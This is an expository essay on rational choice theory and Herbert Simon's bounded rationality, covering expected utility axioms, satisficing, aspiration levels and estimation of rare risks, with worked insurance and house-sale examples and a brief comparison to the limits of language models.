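# Bounded rationality and rational choice theory as models of risk in people and AI systems

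## Decisions under risk and the rational choice model

In rational choice theory, a decision-maker has consistent preferences and picks the available option that ranks highest by them. This is the standard model of behaviour in economics. When the results of a choice depend on chance, economists define the best option as the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The best-known alternative is bounded rationality, the name Herbert Simon (1916–2001) gave to purposeful choice by an agent with limited information, knowledge and computing capacity. Simon was an American political scientist by training who also worked in economics, psychology and computer science. Researchers in artificial intelligence, as well as those who study people, have since taken up his theory.

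Rational choice theory and bounded rationality both matter for estimating risk, because many risks depend on someone's decisions. The chance that a flood ruins a household depends on the river and on whether the household bought insurance, and the chance of an accident at a chemical plant depends on the valves and on what the operator does when an alarm sounds. An analyst can measure the river and test the valves, but she has to assume something about how the household and the operator choose. If she assumes that they find and take the best available action, she will usually estimate a lower risk than if she assumes that they overlook options, misjudge probabilities or run out of time.

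### Risk, uncertainty and the uses of a theory

Economists use "risk" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it covers any unpleasant possibility. They follow the American economist Frank Knight, who proposed in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that "risk" refer to chances that someone can measure and "uncertainty" to chances that nobody can. Under risk, the decision-maker knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation (a fair die) or from past statistics (house fires). Under uncertainty, the situation is too nearly unique to belong to such a group. An insurer with 10,000 similar houses, each with a 1% chance of fire in a year, can expect about 100 fires, and if the fires are independent, the total will seldom fall below 80 or rise above 120. A firm launching a new kind of product has no comparable set of earlier launches from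 which to estimate its chances.

Knight conceded that a person facing one isolated case turns her opinion into something like odds and acts on them, whether they come from statistics or a hunch. The source of the odds matters to those who can pool cases, such as insurers, and to anyone who must judge how good the odds are.

Theories of choice also have different aims, and much of the disagreement over rational choice comes from confusing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* distinguishes descriptive theories, which explain or predict what people choose, from normative theories, which set the standard for judging a choice, and prescriptive theories, which recommend how people should choose given their abilities. The entry uses arithmetic as an example. Giuseppe Peano's axioms define a correct sum for children and adults alike, but they are unsuitable for teaching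 a six-year-old and do not describe how a person adds 17 and 25 in her head. Similarly, forecasting how many households will lack flood cover requires a descriptive theory, judging whether those households chose well requires a normative one, and writing a leaflet to advise them requires a prescriptive one. Expected utility might be right for one of these tasks and wrong for the other two.

### Expected utility and its axioms

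Suppose an option A can lead to outcomes x₁, x₂, … xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, which add up to 1. Write u(x) for the utility of an outcome, a number that measures how much the decision-maker values it. The expected utility of the option is then

EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and the rule is to choose the option for which this sum is largest. The formula leaves two things open. It does not fix where the utility numbers come from, and it gives no reason why a sensible person should care about a weighted average in the first place. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered both points in 1944. They started from preferences between gambles and asked which conditions those preferences must meet for the formula to fit them. Their conditions, or axioms, come under three heads.

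Ordering means that the person can compare any two options, preferring one or being indifferent, and that her comparisons do not run in a circle. If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the usual defence of the ban on circles, the "money pump". Suppose someone would willingly swap A for B and B for C, yet strictly prefers A to C. She starts with A, makes both swaps, and then pays a small sum to exchange C for A. She is back where she started, minus the money, and her preferences allow the same trades again.

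Continuity requires that if a person ranks three outcomes from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good to her as the middle one. This means no outcome is so terrible that she would refuse every gamble that includes it, however small its probability. Many people are reluctant to accept this when the terrible outcome is death and the prize is ten dollars, but, as the encyclopedia points out, they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

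Independence means that whatever two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them. If a person prefers a train ticket to a concert ticket, she should also prefer a 30% chance of the train ticket to a 30% chance of the concert ticket, because the remaining 70% chance of getting nothing is the same in both gambles. Independence is the most troublesome of the axioms, since both people and language models systematically violate it.

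Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which she always ranks gambles by their expected utility. The proof also shows how to measure the function. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then offer her a lottery between the two and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4, because ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. If we had used 1 and 5 instead of 0 and 1, Bangkok would have utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. The zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales, so utility in this sense gives no basis for comparing one person's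 satisfaction with another's.

The theorem shows that a person's preferences meet the axioms if and only if they rank options by expected utility. It does not show that anyone's preferences do meet the axioms, or that a person whose preferences meet them multiplies probabilities by utilities in her head.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, so it applies to risk in Knight's sense. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to cases in which the decision-maker has only her own beliefs to go on. If she would rather stake a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, she evidently thinks heads more likely. Savage showed that preferences over a wide enough range of such bets, if they satisfy his axioms, determine both a utility function and a set of personal probabilities. The approach can therefore be used under uncertainty too, but Savage's result does not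 establish whether those probabilities are reliable. Simon (2000), in *Bounded Rationality in Social Science*, complained that theorists who spoke of "subjective" expectations had avoided the question of where a decision-maker's probabilities come from.

### A worked example: insuring a house

A house owner with a total wealth of 100,000 faces a 1% chance of losing 50,000 to a fire this year. Her expected loss is 0.01 × 50,000 = 500, so if she cared only about her average wealth, she would pay at most 500 for full insurance.

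Most people find that a large loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. A simple way to express this is to let utility be the natural logarithm of wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli did when he stated the expected utility rule in 1738. On this scale, a fall from 100,000 to 50,000 lowers utility by 0.69, while a rise from 100,000 to 150,000 raises it by only 0.41.

- Without insurance, her expected utility is 0.99 × ln(100,000) + 0.01 × ln(50,000), which comes to 11.50599.
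- With full insurance at a premium P, she has 100,000 − P whatever happens, so her utility is ln(100,000 − P).
- The two are equal when 100,000 − P = 99,309, that is, when P is about 691.

The owner should therefore accept any premium below 691, although her expected loss is only 500. At a premium of 600, the insurer collects 100 more than it pays out on average, which covers its staff and capital costs, and she still prefers being insured. The formula explains why insurance markets exist even though premiums exceed average claims.

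The model also predicts who buys insurance. If the owner had a wealth of 1,000,000 and everything else stayed the same, her highest acceptable premium would drop to about 513, because a loss of 50,000 would be a much smaller share of her wealth. At a premium of 600, the poorer owner insures and the richer one does not. But the prediction's accuracy depends on the beliefs assumed. If the first owner wrongly thinks that the chance of fire is one in a thousand, the same formula gives her a ceiling of about 69, and she turns down the policy at 600. She has maximised expected utility given her beliefs, yet remains exposed to a fire that would take half of what she owns. An analyst who assumed both rational choice and correct beliefs would have wrongly predicted that she would buy the policy.

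### The case for the theory

Much of the theory's appeal is that it allows a person to want anything, as long as her preferences are consistent. The money pump argument gives her a reason to care about consistency by her own standards, because inconsistent preferences can lead her to accept a series of trades that leaves her with less money.

The rational choice model is a natural standard for advice, because an adviser can take the client's aims as given, put in the best available probabilities, and work out which option serves those aims. Simon, though no partisan of the theory, had done such work himself. His Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon 1978), describes a problem he worked on with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth. A company faces orders that rise and fall unpredictably. It can hold large stocks or keep changing its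 output and workforce, but both are expensive. The best policy is generally very hard to calculate. Simon and his colleagues assumed that every cost was quadratic, which reduced the best policy to a simple linear rule that needs only the average of expected sales, not the rest of their distribution. The rule is optimal for the simplified model, but Simon observed that it is at best satisfactory for the real company. A satisfactory rule can still be useful, and he reported some agreement that formal procedures for reordering stock had significantly cut American firms' average inventories.

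The theory looks far less plausible as a description of people, since hardly anyone computes logarithms before buying insurance. The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic answer in 1953. He argued that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions are good enough for the purpose, or better than those of its rivals, and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiard player, he wrote, makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could solve them instantly. The player does not know the formulas, but they predict his shots well because a player must be able to reach much the same result to be an expert. Friedman thought firms similarly behave as if they maximised their expected returns, because those that fall far short tend to lose resources and disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*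 lists prediction and description as separate uses of expected utility, since the theory may predict people's choices correctly even if it misdescribes their mental processes.

### Simon's reply to the "as if" defence

Simon devoted a good part of his Nobel lecture to this argument. Friedman had compared economic theory to the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance and still predicts the fall of a ball from a roof. Simon accepted the physics but drew the opposite conclusion, because the law works only where ignoring the air is nearly accurate. Nobody would use it to predict how fast a heavy body sinks in molasses. Users of a theory can therefore judge where to rely on it by how realistic its assumptions are.

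Simon also argued that the successful predictions economists relied on gave the classical theory little support, since other theories make them too. Demand for a good generally falls when its price rises, as it should if shoppers maximise utility. But the economist Gary Becker, who favoured the theory, had shown in 1962 that demand would also fall under many other rules of choice, including irrational ones. A higher price shrinks what a budget can buy, so even a person who shops at random will on average buy less. The pay of top executives, which grows with the logarithm of company size, was harder to explain by maximisation. Economists could derive that pattern from profit maximisation only by adding special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed, whereas Simon derived it from a single convention about the ratio between a manager's salary and those of his immediate subordinates.

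When researchers looked at individual choices directly, the predictions of expected utility theory failed. Simon cited experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people sometimes gave far too little weight to what they already knew and at other times barely changed their judgments in response to new evidence. He also cited a field study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, in which people's decisions about whether to buy flood insurance departed widely from the theory's predictions. Simon and Friedman agreed that people do not actually calculate expected utility, but Simon concluded from this evidence that they do not even behave as if they did.

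Simon granted that the classical theory, with suitable changes, might be adequate for economies that are fairly stable and close to competitive equilibrium. In 2000 he also admitted that it is hard to say exactly what empirical predictions bounded rationality makes. Friedman had insisted that a critic must offer a theory that predicts better, and bounded rationality cannot meet that demand until someone fills in the details for a particular case.

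The "as if" defence is doubtful for the estimation of risk because it relies on practice and selection, and rare disasters provide neither. The billiard player has taken thousands of shots, and the badly run firm goes out of business. But a house owner who never insures against a 1% annual chance of fire has a 74% chance of going thirty years without one. Over those years she is richer than her insured neighbours by the amount of the premiums, so her experience reinforces her mistake. An analyst can reasonably start by assuming that people maximise where feedback is frequent and errors cause immediate harm, but for rare and severe losses she needs separate evidence about how people choose.

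### What the calculation needs

The insurance example was easy because the owner had two options, two outcomes, a known probability and a formula for her tastes. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a paper of 1955, pointed out how much a decision-maker needs before she can carry out such a calculation in a real situation. For the house owner, the requirements would come to this:

- She needs all the options. Besides full cover there are partial policies, other insurers, smoke alarms, rewiring and a move to another house.
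- She needs all the outcomes of each option, described exactly. As Simon put it, the scheme has no room for "unanticipated consequences", such as an insurer that goes bankrupt in the same week as the fire.
- She needs a probability for every outcome.
- She needs a complete and consistent ranking, in which money, family photographs and the safety of her children all find a place on one scale. The ranking must also hold for the future, when she will live with the result.
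- She needs to do the computation. Thirty precautions that she can either take or leave give about a billion different plans. Add ten hazards that may or may not strike, and there are over a trillion combinations of plan and event to evaluate.

Simon found no evidence that people perform these computations in situations of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious. A faster machine does not remove the difficulty. Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, noted that the probabilities and utilities the ideal requires may contain too much information for any computer to represent, even with efficient methods, and that some researchers think no physical system could optimise as fast as people decide.

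Even a decision-maker with perfect information needs time and effort to work out what follows from it. Savage illustrated this problem for his own theory in 1967, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints. Suppose a person must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from the definition of π, which she knows, and the axioms of probability require her to give probability 1 to whatever follows from what she knows, so she has to compute the digit to satisfy them. If the prize is 10 euros, a blind guess among ten digits is worth 1 euro on average, so computing the answer gains her 9 euros. If the time and effort are worth more than that to her, she would do better to guess, even though this violates the axioms. Savage wondered whether the theory could be amended to account for the effort of thinking. He was inclined to believe that the attempt would lead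 to paradox, but he could not prove it.

### Simon's three limits

Simon met the problem in 1934 and 1935, long before he had a theory of it, while studying how the city of Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department managed them jointly. The two agencies agreed on the programme's aims but fought constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money from one to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. Simon recalled that the officials could not do this. Nobody had any measure of how much good a dollar did in either use. The public works official saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation official saw it as a place where children play under adult guidance, and each judged the budget accordingly.

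Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) treated rationality as bounded wherever it falls short of omniscience. Two later papers explained how such choices are made. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) focused on the decision-maker, and *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) focused on the decision-maker's environment. Their central idea is satisficing, which means searching through options and taking the first that meets a set standard. The phrase "bounded rationality" first appeared in *Models of Man* (1957), and Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture reviewed the whole programme.

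Simon's lists of what limits rationality vary from text to text. In the lecture he named ignorance of alternatives, uncertainty about outside events, and inability to calculate consequences. A short reference entry on the 1955 paper, also titled *Bounded Rationality*, lists available information, the mind's computational capacity, and the time for making the decision. For studying error, it helps to sort these limits by what the decision-maker lacks. She may lack data, meaning observations from which to estimate how likely an outcome is; knowledge, meaning an adequate picture of the options and their possible consequences; or computing time, meaning the capacity to work out what her data and knowledge imply before she must decide. A house owner may end up with the wrong insurance policy because she has never seen fire statistics, because she has never heard of partial cover, or because she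 knows about both but has only five minutes to sign. She would need a different kind of help in each case.

The same limits apply to the AI systems to which people now bring such questions. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue text, which lets it answer questions and carry out tasks. Its data are the training text and whatever the user supplies, and if neither contains the fire record of a particular street, the model can only estimate the risk from streets in general. Its knowledge is the picture of the world it formed in training, which may omit options or dangers that few people have written about or that arose later. Its computing time depends on how it answers. A model that replies at once performs a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each fragment of a word, however hard the question. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write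 out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more time and computation. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes such models as generating and comparing several possible results before choosing one, and links their spread to better performance in mathematics. Longer reasoning eases the shortage of computing time and can draw out what the model's knowledge implies, but it cannot supply missing data such as a street's fire record.

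## Simon's alternative: search until an option is good enough

In a 1955 paper, Simon proposed a way of choosing that an agent with limited data, knowledge and computing time could carry out. He kept the standard model's options, outcomes and pay-offs (the value of each outcome), but required the agent to do less with them. He based the procedure on everyday observation, not experiments, and did not assume that people always use every part of it.

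### The procedure of 1955

The agent chooses among the options she considers, which may be far fewer than the options she has and may not include the best one. A house owner who wants to sell may think of two local estate agents but not of holding an auction or offering the house to her tenant, who would pay more.

Simon's decision-maker also sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of giving each one a utility. Simon imagined a seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price for a house, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call this dividing line the aspiration level. The split treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike, although any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before she sees the next. The split can also be a fair approximation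 to her preferences if money beyond a certain point adds little to her satisfaction.

Planners can reduce their work in a similar way in linear programming, a method for planning under limits such as a fixed workforce and supply of steel. Finding a feasible plan, which stays within the limits, is a different task from finding the optimal plan, which also has the highest pay-off. If planners require only a pay-off above a stated amount, that requirement becomes one more limit. They can then stop at the first plan that meets all the limits, without checking whether a better one exists.

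Sorting outcomes also helps the agent decide where to look for information. At first she has only a rough idea of which options lead to which outcomes. She picks out some outcomes that would satisfy her, gathers information only about the options that might lead to them, and looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Once she has found one, more information cannot improve her choice by her own standard, which only separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones.

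Many choices involve several goals, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. The standard model requires a rate of exchange between them, such as how much extra salary would make up for a worse climate. Simon's agent sets a separate minimum for each goal and accepts a job that meets them all. If V₁, V₂, … Vₙ are the pay-offs on the n goals and k₁, k₂, … kₙ are the minima, an outcome is satisfactory when Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i. The formula also applies to a committee in which each member has her own minimum.

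Simon applied the same formula to risk. The agent lists an option's possible outcomes and accepts the option only if they all reach the minimum, so she needs no probabilities. Suppose the owner in the insurance example, who had 100,000 and could lose half of it to a fire, wants to end the year with at least 90,000. Going without insurance fails the test, because a fire would leave her with 50,000. Full insurance passes at any premium up to 10,000, whereas the most she would pay under the expected utility calculation was 691. Her rule protects her from the loss, but it lets her pay far too much, and it would give the same answer if the chance of fire were one in a million. In a draft of the paper dated 1953, Simon also listed a rule without this defect, under which the agent accepts an option if the total probability of its unsatisfactory outcomes is below a small limit. But to use that rule,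 she again needs data to estimate probabilities.

Finally, the agent examines her options one after another and takes the first that is good enough. This step gives satisficing its name, and it can save most of the work. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate plays it without looking for another.

### Fewer than 100 lines of play out of 10²⁴

Simon thought that chess players use this procedure in the middle and end of a game. A player about to make White's twentieth move has in mind some clearly won positions she might reach by the thirtieth. She picks a move that leads to one of them if Black plays in a certain way, and then considers Black's other replies. If any reply lets Black escape, she drops the move and tries another. She only has to notice when a position changes from won to drawn, say, or from drawn to lost, so she does not need to score positions on a fine scale.

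Simon estimated the saving using two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, or a little over thirty legal moves at each turn. With his procedure he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations. Two positions are a small sample, and he noted that the saving depends on the game, because players must be able to recognise a good share of the won positions as won. But later research supported the figure. Simon reported in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) that expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move. They can be so selective because they remember many common patterns of pieces and ways of exploiting them. A beginner who limited herself to 100 branches would often pick the wrong ones.

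The shortcut introduces risk into a game whose rules involve no chance. A player with unlimited computing power would face no uncertainty about what the position allows. In a passage quoted in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, Simon attributes the player's uncertainty to "computational inability" in "a perfectly certain environment". An opponent can also exploit the resulting errors. In the 1953 draft, Simon described an attacker who counts a defensible position as clearly won, or who looks at only one side of the board. The defender's task is to find the lines that the attacker has analysed badly, so an analyst who treated the attacker's oversights as random noise would underestimate how often they lose her the game.

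### How the standard moves

The procedure described so far may yield many acceptable options or none. Simon dealt with both cases by letting the aspiration level change with experience. The level rises when the agent easily finds satisfactory options, so fewer pass, and falls when she struggles to find them, until something passes. He called this "a vague principle" and noted that one could make it precise in several ways.

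The agent can also keep her standard and widen her search. When nothing she has considered is good enough, she looks for new options, and when good options are plentiful, she considers fewer. Simon described an agent as more persistent the more she widens her search instead of lowering her standard. He had seen people widen their search when he gave students and friends a problem in which the pay-off depended heavily on an unpredictable event. They disliked an option that promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds, and tried to invent safer options that the problem did not allow. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) combines an adjustable standard with an adjustable limit on the number of options searched, so a search can end even when no option has met the standard.

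Simon did not specify how an agent adjusts several minima at once. The German economist Reinhard Selten, who began work on the problem with Heinz Sauermann in the early 1960s, proposed a procedure in his aspiration adaptation theory. Suppose a firm has targets for profit, market share and cash in hand. The managers change one target at a time, by one step. If they cannot meet all the present targets together, they lower the one they are most willing to relax. If they can, they raise the one they consider most urgent, and they stop when no further step up is feasible. They never have to decide how much profit a point of market share is worth, but their final targets can depend on where they started.

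Managers with several goals must also divide their attention. In *Satisficing*, the economist Roy Radner studied a manager who always works on whichever activity is doing worst, known as "putting out fires". In his model, an activity improves on average while the manager attends to it and deteriorates on average while she does not. If each of two activities gains 3 points in a week with attention and loses 1 point in a week without it, she ends up giving each about half her time, and each gains an average of 1 point a week. Radner proved that if any way of dividing her time has a chance of keeping all the activities above zero for ever, putting out fires does too. That chance may be lower than under the best division, however, and the manager in the model always knows which activity is doing worst.

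Lowering a standard is safe only if the agent soon learns when the standard is too low. A seller who cuts her asking price sees within days what buyers will pay. A plant manager who cannot fit in monthly valve inspections and settles for quarterly ones also lowers her standard, but she may not learn the effect until a valve fails years later.

### Selling a house in five days

In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon asked how the house seller should set her acceptance price if she had all the information she could want. His answer is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose she receives one offer a day for five days, and each offer is equally likely to lie anywhere between $100,000 and $200,000. She cannot return to an offer she has refused, and if she reaches the fifth day she must take whatever comes. The best policy comes from working backwards:

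- The fifth offer is worth $150,000 on average.
- On day four she should therefore accept anything above $150,000. Half of all offers pass, and those average $175,000. Otherwise she gets the fifth offer. Reaching day four is thus worth ½ × 175,000 + ½ × 150,000 = $162,500.
- This makes $162,500 her threshold on day three. Repeating the calculation gives thresholds of about $169,500 for day two and $174,200 for day one, and an average sale price of about $177,500.

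Simon proved that on any day, the best acceptance price equals the average price she can expect if she refuses today's offer and makes the best choices afterward.

A satisficer might instead choose one threshold and keep it for the first four days. The table compares several such sellers with the best policy.

| Seller's rule | Average price | Chance of being left with the fifth offer |
|---|---|---|
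| Best policy, threshold falling from $174,200 | $177,500 | 16% |
| Fixed threshold of $167,000 | $176,700 | 20% |
| Fixed threshold of $150,000 | $173,400 | 6% |
| Fixed threshold of $180,000 | $173,600 | 41% |
| Fixed threshold of $195,000 | $158,800 | 81% |
| Start at $195,000, cut by $10,000 a day | $172,900 | 39% |
| Take the first offer | $150,000 | 0% |

A threshold of $167,000 is about the best fixed one and costs the seller less than 0.5% of the best average. Any threshold between $150,000 and $180,000 brings her at least $173,400 on average. Satisficing can therefore cost very little, and its main risk is a badly set standard. With a threshold of $195,000, the seller usually refuses four offers and has to take the fifth, so on average she earns only $8,800 more than someone with no standard. She can avoid most of the loss relative to the best average if she starts at $195,000 and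 lowers her threshold by $10,000 a day.

Simon observed that the seller needs virtually complete knowledge of how likely each offer is on every remaining day to compute the best policy's thresholds. Once she has a threshold, she only has to see whether an offer exceeds it. Simon also described a seller who lacks these probabilities. She assumes some price at which she could certainly sell in the end, starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts her price until she gets an offer she accepts. She still needs a rough idea of the market, or she may start much too high and adjust too slowly.

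Wrong information can also reverse the ranking. Suppose buyers have become poorer and offers now lie between $80,000 and $180,000, but the seller still uses the thresholds that were best for the old range. She will average about $150,500, while a neighbour with a fixed threshold of $150,000 will average about $156,600.

Sometimes a fixed aspiration level is exactly optimal. Radner gives the case of a searcher who knows the distribution of offers, pays a constant cost for each one and keeps the best offer she has seen. Her best rule is to stop at the first offer that reaches a certain level. But he points out that in other fairly simple search problems, no rule based on an aspiration level is optimal, even if the level changes with experience.

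### The environment and the two blades

How well a simple rule works depends on where an agent uses it. In his 1956 sequel, Simon imagined an organism that needs only food, which lies in small, widely scattered heaps along a network of branching paths. The organism has no utility function and compares no options, but wanders at random until it sees a heap, then goes to it and eats.

Four quantities determine whether it survives: the share p of branching points that have food, the number d of paths leading on from each point, the number v of moves ahead that the organism can see, and the number H of moves it can make between meals without starving. Each move brings about dᵛ new points into view, and the organism must see food at least v moves before its reserves run out. The chance that it starves before its next meal is therefore

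(1 − p)^((H − v) × dᵛ)

Suppose that one point in 10,000 has food, that ten paths lead on from each point, and that the organism can go 50 moves without eating. If it sees three moves ahead, its chance of starving is 0.9%. If it sees only two moves ahead, the chance is 62%. If it sees two moves ahead but food is ten times as common, the chance is 0.8%. Knowing how far the organism can see is therefore not enough to tell whether it is in danger.

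Simon later compared the mind and its environment to the blades of a pair of scissors. Petracca (2021), in *Embodying Bounded Rationality*, traces the comparison to a 1972 book by Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell. Simon and Newell wrote that just as scissors need two blades to cut paper, a theory of thinking must analyze both the task environment and the limits on how people adapt to it. Petracca adds that Kahneman and Tversky's research on biases concentrated on only one blade, limited cognition.

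An agent's environment can reduce the searching she has to do. *Sorting and filtering as effective rational choice procedures* (2018) models a shopper on an online platform that can sort products and filter out those lacking some feature. A shopper who sorts flats by rent and filters out those with fewer than two bedrooms can take the first on the list. If rent and the number of bedrooms are all she cares about, she has found the cheapest suitable flat without comparing any herself. She took the first acceptable option, as a satisficer does, and it was the one a maximiser would have chosen. If the platform put sponsored flats at the top instead, the same habit would give her a worse flat.

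### Substantive and procedural rationality

If a rule that compares almost no options can produce a good choice, it matters whether "rational" describes the choice or the way the agent reached it. In his 1976 paper, Simon called behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". He illustrated the difference with the problem of finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals. For given prices and foods, the problem has a correct answer, and a person's diet is substantively rational if it matches that answer. To judge whether she was procedurally rational, we have to know how she looked for the answer and how much effort the search took.

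For harder problems, an agent may have no practical way to find the substantively rational answer. Simon's example was the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different tours. He argued that in such cases a theory of rationality has to be a theory of efficient ways to find good solutions. The standard for a good procedure changes as people invent new ones. Mathematicians have since found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of cities without checking every tour.

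In one experiment that Simon discussed, subjects try to predict the next symbol in a random sequence made up of 70% Xs and 30% Os. Someone who always predicts X is right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does this. Most people look for a pattern and end up predicting X about 70% of the time, which makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Their predictions are substantively irrational, but it is less clear that their procedure is irrational, because looking for patterns is a sensible habit when few sequences in the world are random. A risk analyst can predict this error from the procedure but not from the assumption that people maximise their correct answers.

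By this distinction, a satisficer does not necessarily fall short through carelessness. *Mind, rationality, and cognition* presents Simon as holding that people satisfice when they cannot optimise. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), Simon wrote that they accept good enough options because they have no choice, not because they prefer less to more. He also described two ways of coping with a problem too hard to solve exactly. One is to find the best answer to a much simplified version, as he and his colleagues had done for production planning. The other is to look for a satisfactory answer to a more realistic version, as the AI programs he had in mind usually did. He thought either could be better, depending on the problem. Fiori (2011), in *Forms of Bounded Rationality*, likewise describes satisficing as a "weak method", which people use when they do not know the structure of a problem.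 When they do know it, they may have a better method.

### How much the theory predicts

Critics object that satisficing can explain almost any choice after the event. Suppose a shopper takes the third of ten jars of jam. If we don't know her standard or the order in which she looked, we can say that the third jar was the first acceptable one she examined. If she takes the seventh jar tomorrow, we can say that she started at the other end of the shelf or had raised her standard. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) gives this as one possible reason economists were slow to adopt Simon's approach, since what counts as satisficing depends so much on context that it may be unclear which observations would refute it. Simon himself admitted that when several chess moves force mate, it is very hard to predict which one a player will choose, because no theory predicts the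 order in which the player examines them.

Expected utility theory has a similar gap, since an economist who can assume any utility function and any beliefs can also explain a great deal. But its axioms rule out some patterns of choice whatever the person's tastes, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Satisficing does not rule out such patterns when the person's standard and search order are unknown.

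One reply is that the environment often fixes the order. House offers and many job offers arrive in sequence, and a web page lists its results from top to bottom. The theory then makes testable predictions. A satisficer with a fixed standard takes the first offer above it, regardless of what offers would have come later. If she refuses $170,000 for her house on Monday and accepts $160,000 on Tuesday, her standard must have fallen, and a theory of when standards fall can also be tested.

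Another reply is to observe the search itself. Simon cited Geoffrey Clarkson's study of how an investment trust officer picked shares and Peer Soelberg's study of how management graduates chose jobs. He judged that his account of selective search had held up well in such tests, though he conceded that he could name few of them. In a laboratory experiment published in 2011, the economists Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin recorded how subjects' provisional choices changed as they searched. Most subjects examined options one by one and stopped when they found one that met a certain value. That value shifted systematically with the environment, so an analyst who measures someone's standard in one setting cannot assume it holds in another.

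Theorists have also worked out how much can be tested with less information. Giarlotta and Petralia describe a model by Mauro Papi (2012) of a person who goes through several menus in turn until she finds something that beats a reference point. If she finds nothing, she takes the best option she has seen. Papi derived the conditions that her choices must meet to fit the model, depending on whether an observer sees the whole sequence of menus, only the first menu, or none of the sequence.

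A theory can also fit the data because it rules out very little. Selten proposed a measure of predictive success in 1991 that penalises this. Its simplest version is the share of correct predictions minus the share of possible outcomes that the theory allows. Suppose a theory predicts that a seller will accept some price between $100,000 and $200,000 when no other price is possible. It is always right and scores 1 − 1 = 0. A theory that predicts a price between $165,000 and $175,000 and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Giarlotta and colleagues applied a related test in 2022 to many existing models of boundedly rational choice. They found that the fraction of possible choice patterns that each model can explain shrinks towards zero as the number of options grows. This rebuts the objection that such models can explain anything, but only for fully specified models.

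Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, made the aspiration level more exact by using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to study people whose standards are slightly blurred. Such a person's satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays close to 0 below some threshold and close to 1 above it. The researchers proved that if satisfaction is always less than one half away from those values, only one threshold can fit the person's ratings. If two thresholds fit, the rating of any outcome between them would have to be less than one half away from both 0 and 1, which is impossible. An analyst with enough ratings could therefore identify the person's aspiration level. The theorem does not predict that level, so anyone forecasting whether a household will buy flood insurance still has to find out what the household regards as good enough.

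## How too little data produces error

A house buyer may need to know how likely a flood is, regardless of whether she maximises expected utility or satisfices. Without statistics, she has to judge from the cases she has seen, and most people have seen few floods.

### Rare events in small samples

Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of striking on each occasion, independently of earlier occasions. The chance that it never strikes in n occasions is 0.99ⁿ, which is 82% for 20 occasions and 37% for 100. An observer needs 299 occasions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

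If a hazard occurs on 1% of occasions and 1,000 people each watch 20 occasions, about 818 of them will see no bad ones. If they all take the share of bad occasions as their estimate, those 818 will put the hazard at zero. About 165 will see it once and put it at 5%, and the other 17 will put it at 10% or more. The average estimate is 1%, yet more than four in five people underrate the danger. The excessive caution of those who overestimate it does nothing to protect those who underestimate it and go uninsured.

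A careful observer can avoid treating a clean record as proof of safety, since even a 14% hazard would be absent from 20 occasions about 5% of the time. But she can still overestimate the risk. If she starts out thinking every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then after 20 clean occasions she should put the chance of the hazard on the next one at 1 in 22, or 4.5%, which is far too high if the hazard is rare. Whether she overestimates or underestimates the risk therefore depends on what she believed beforehand, and only experiments can show how people actually respond.

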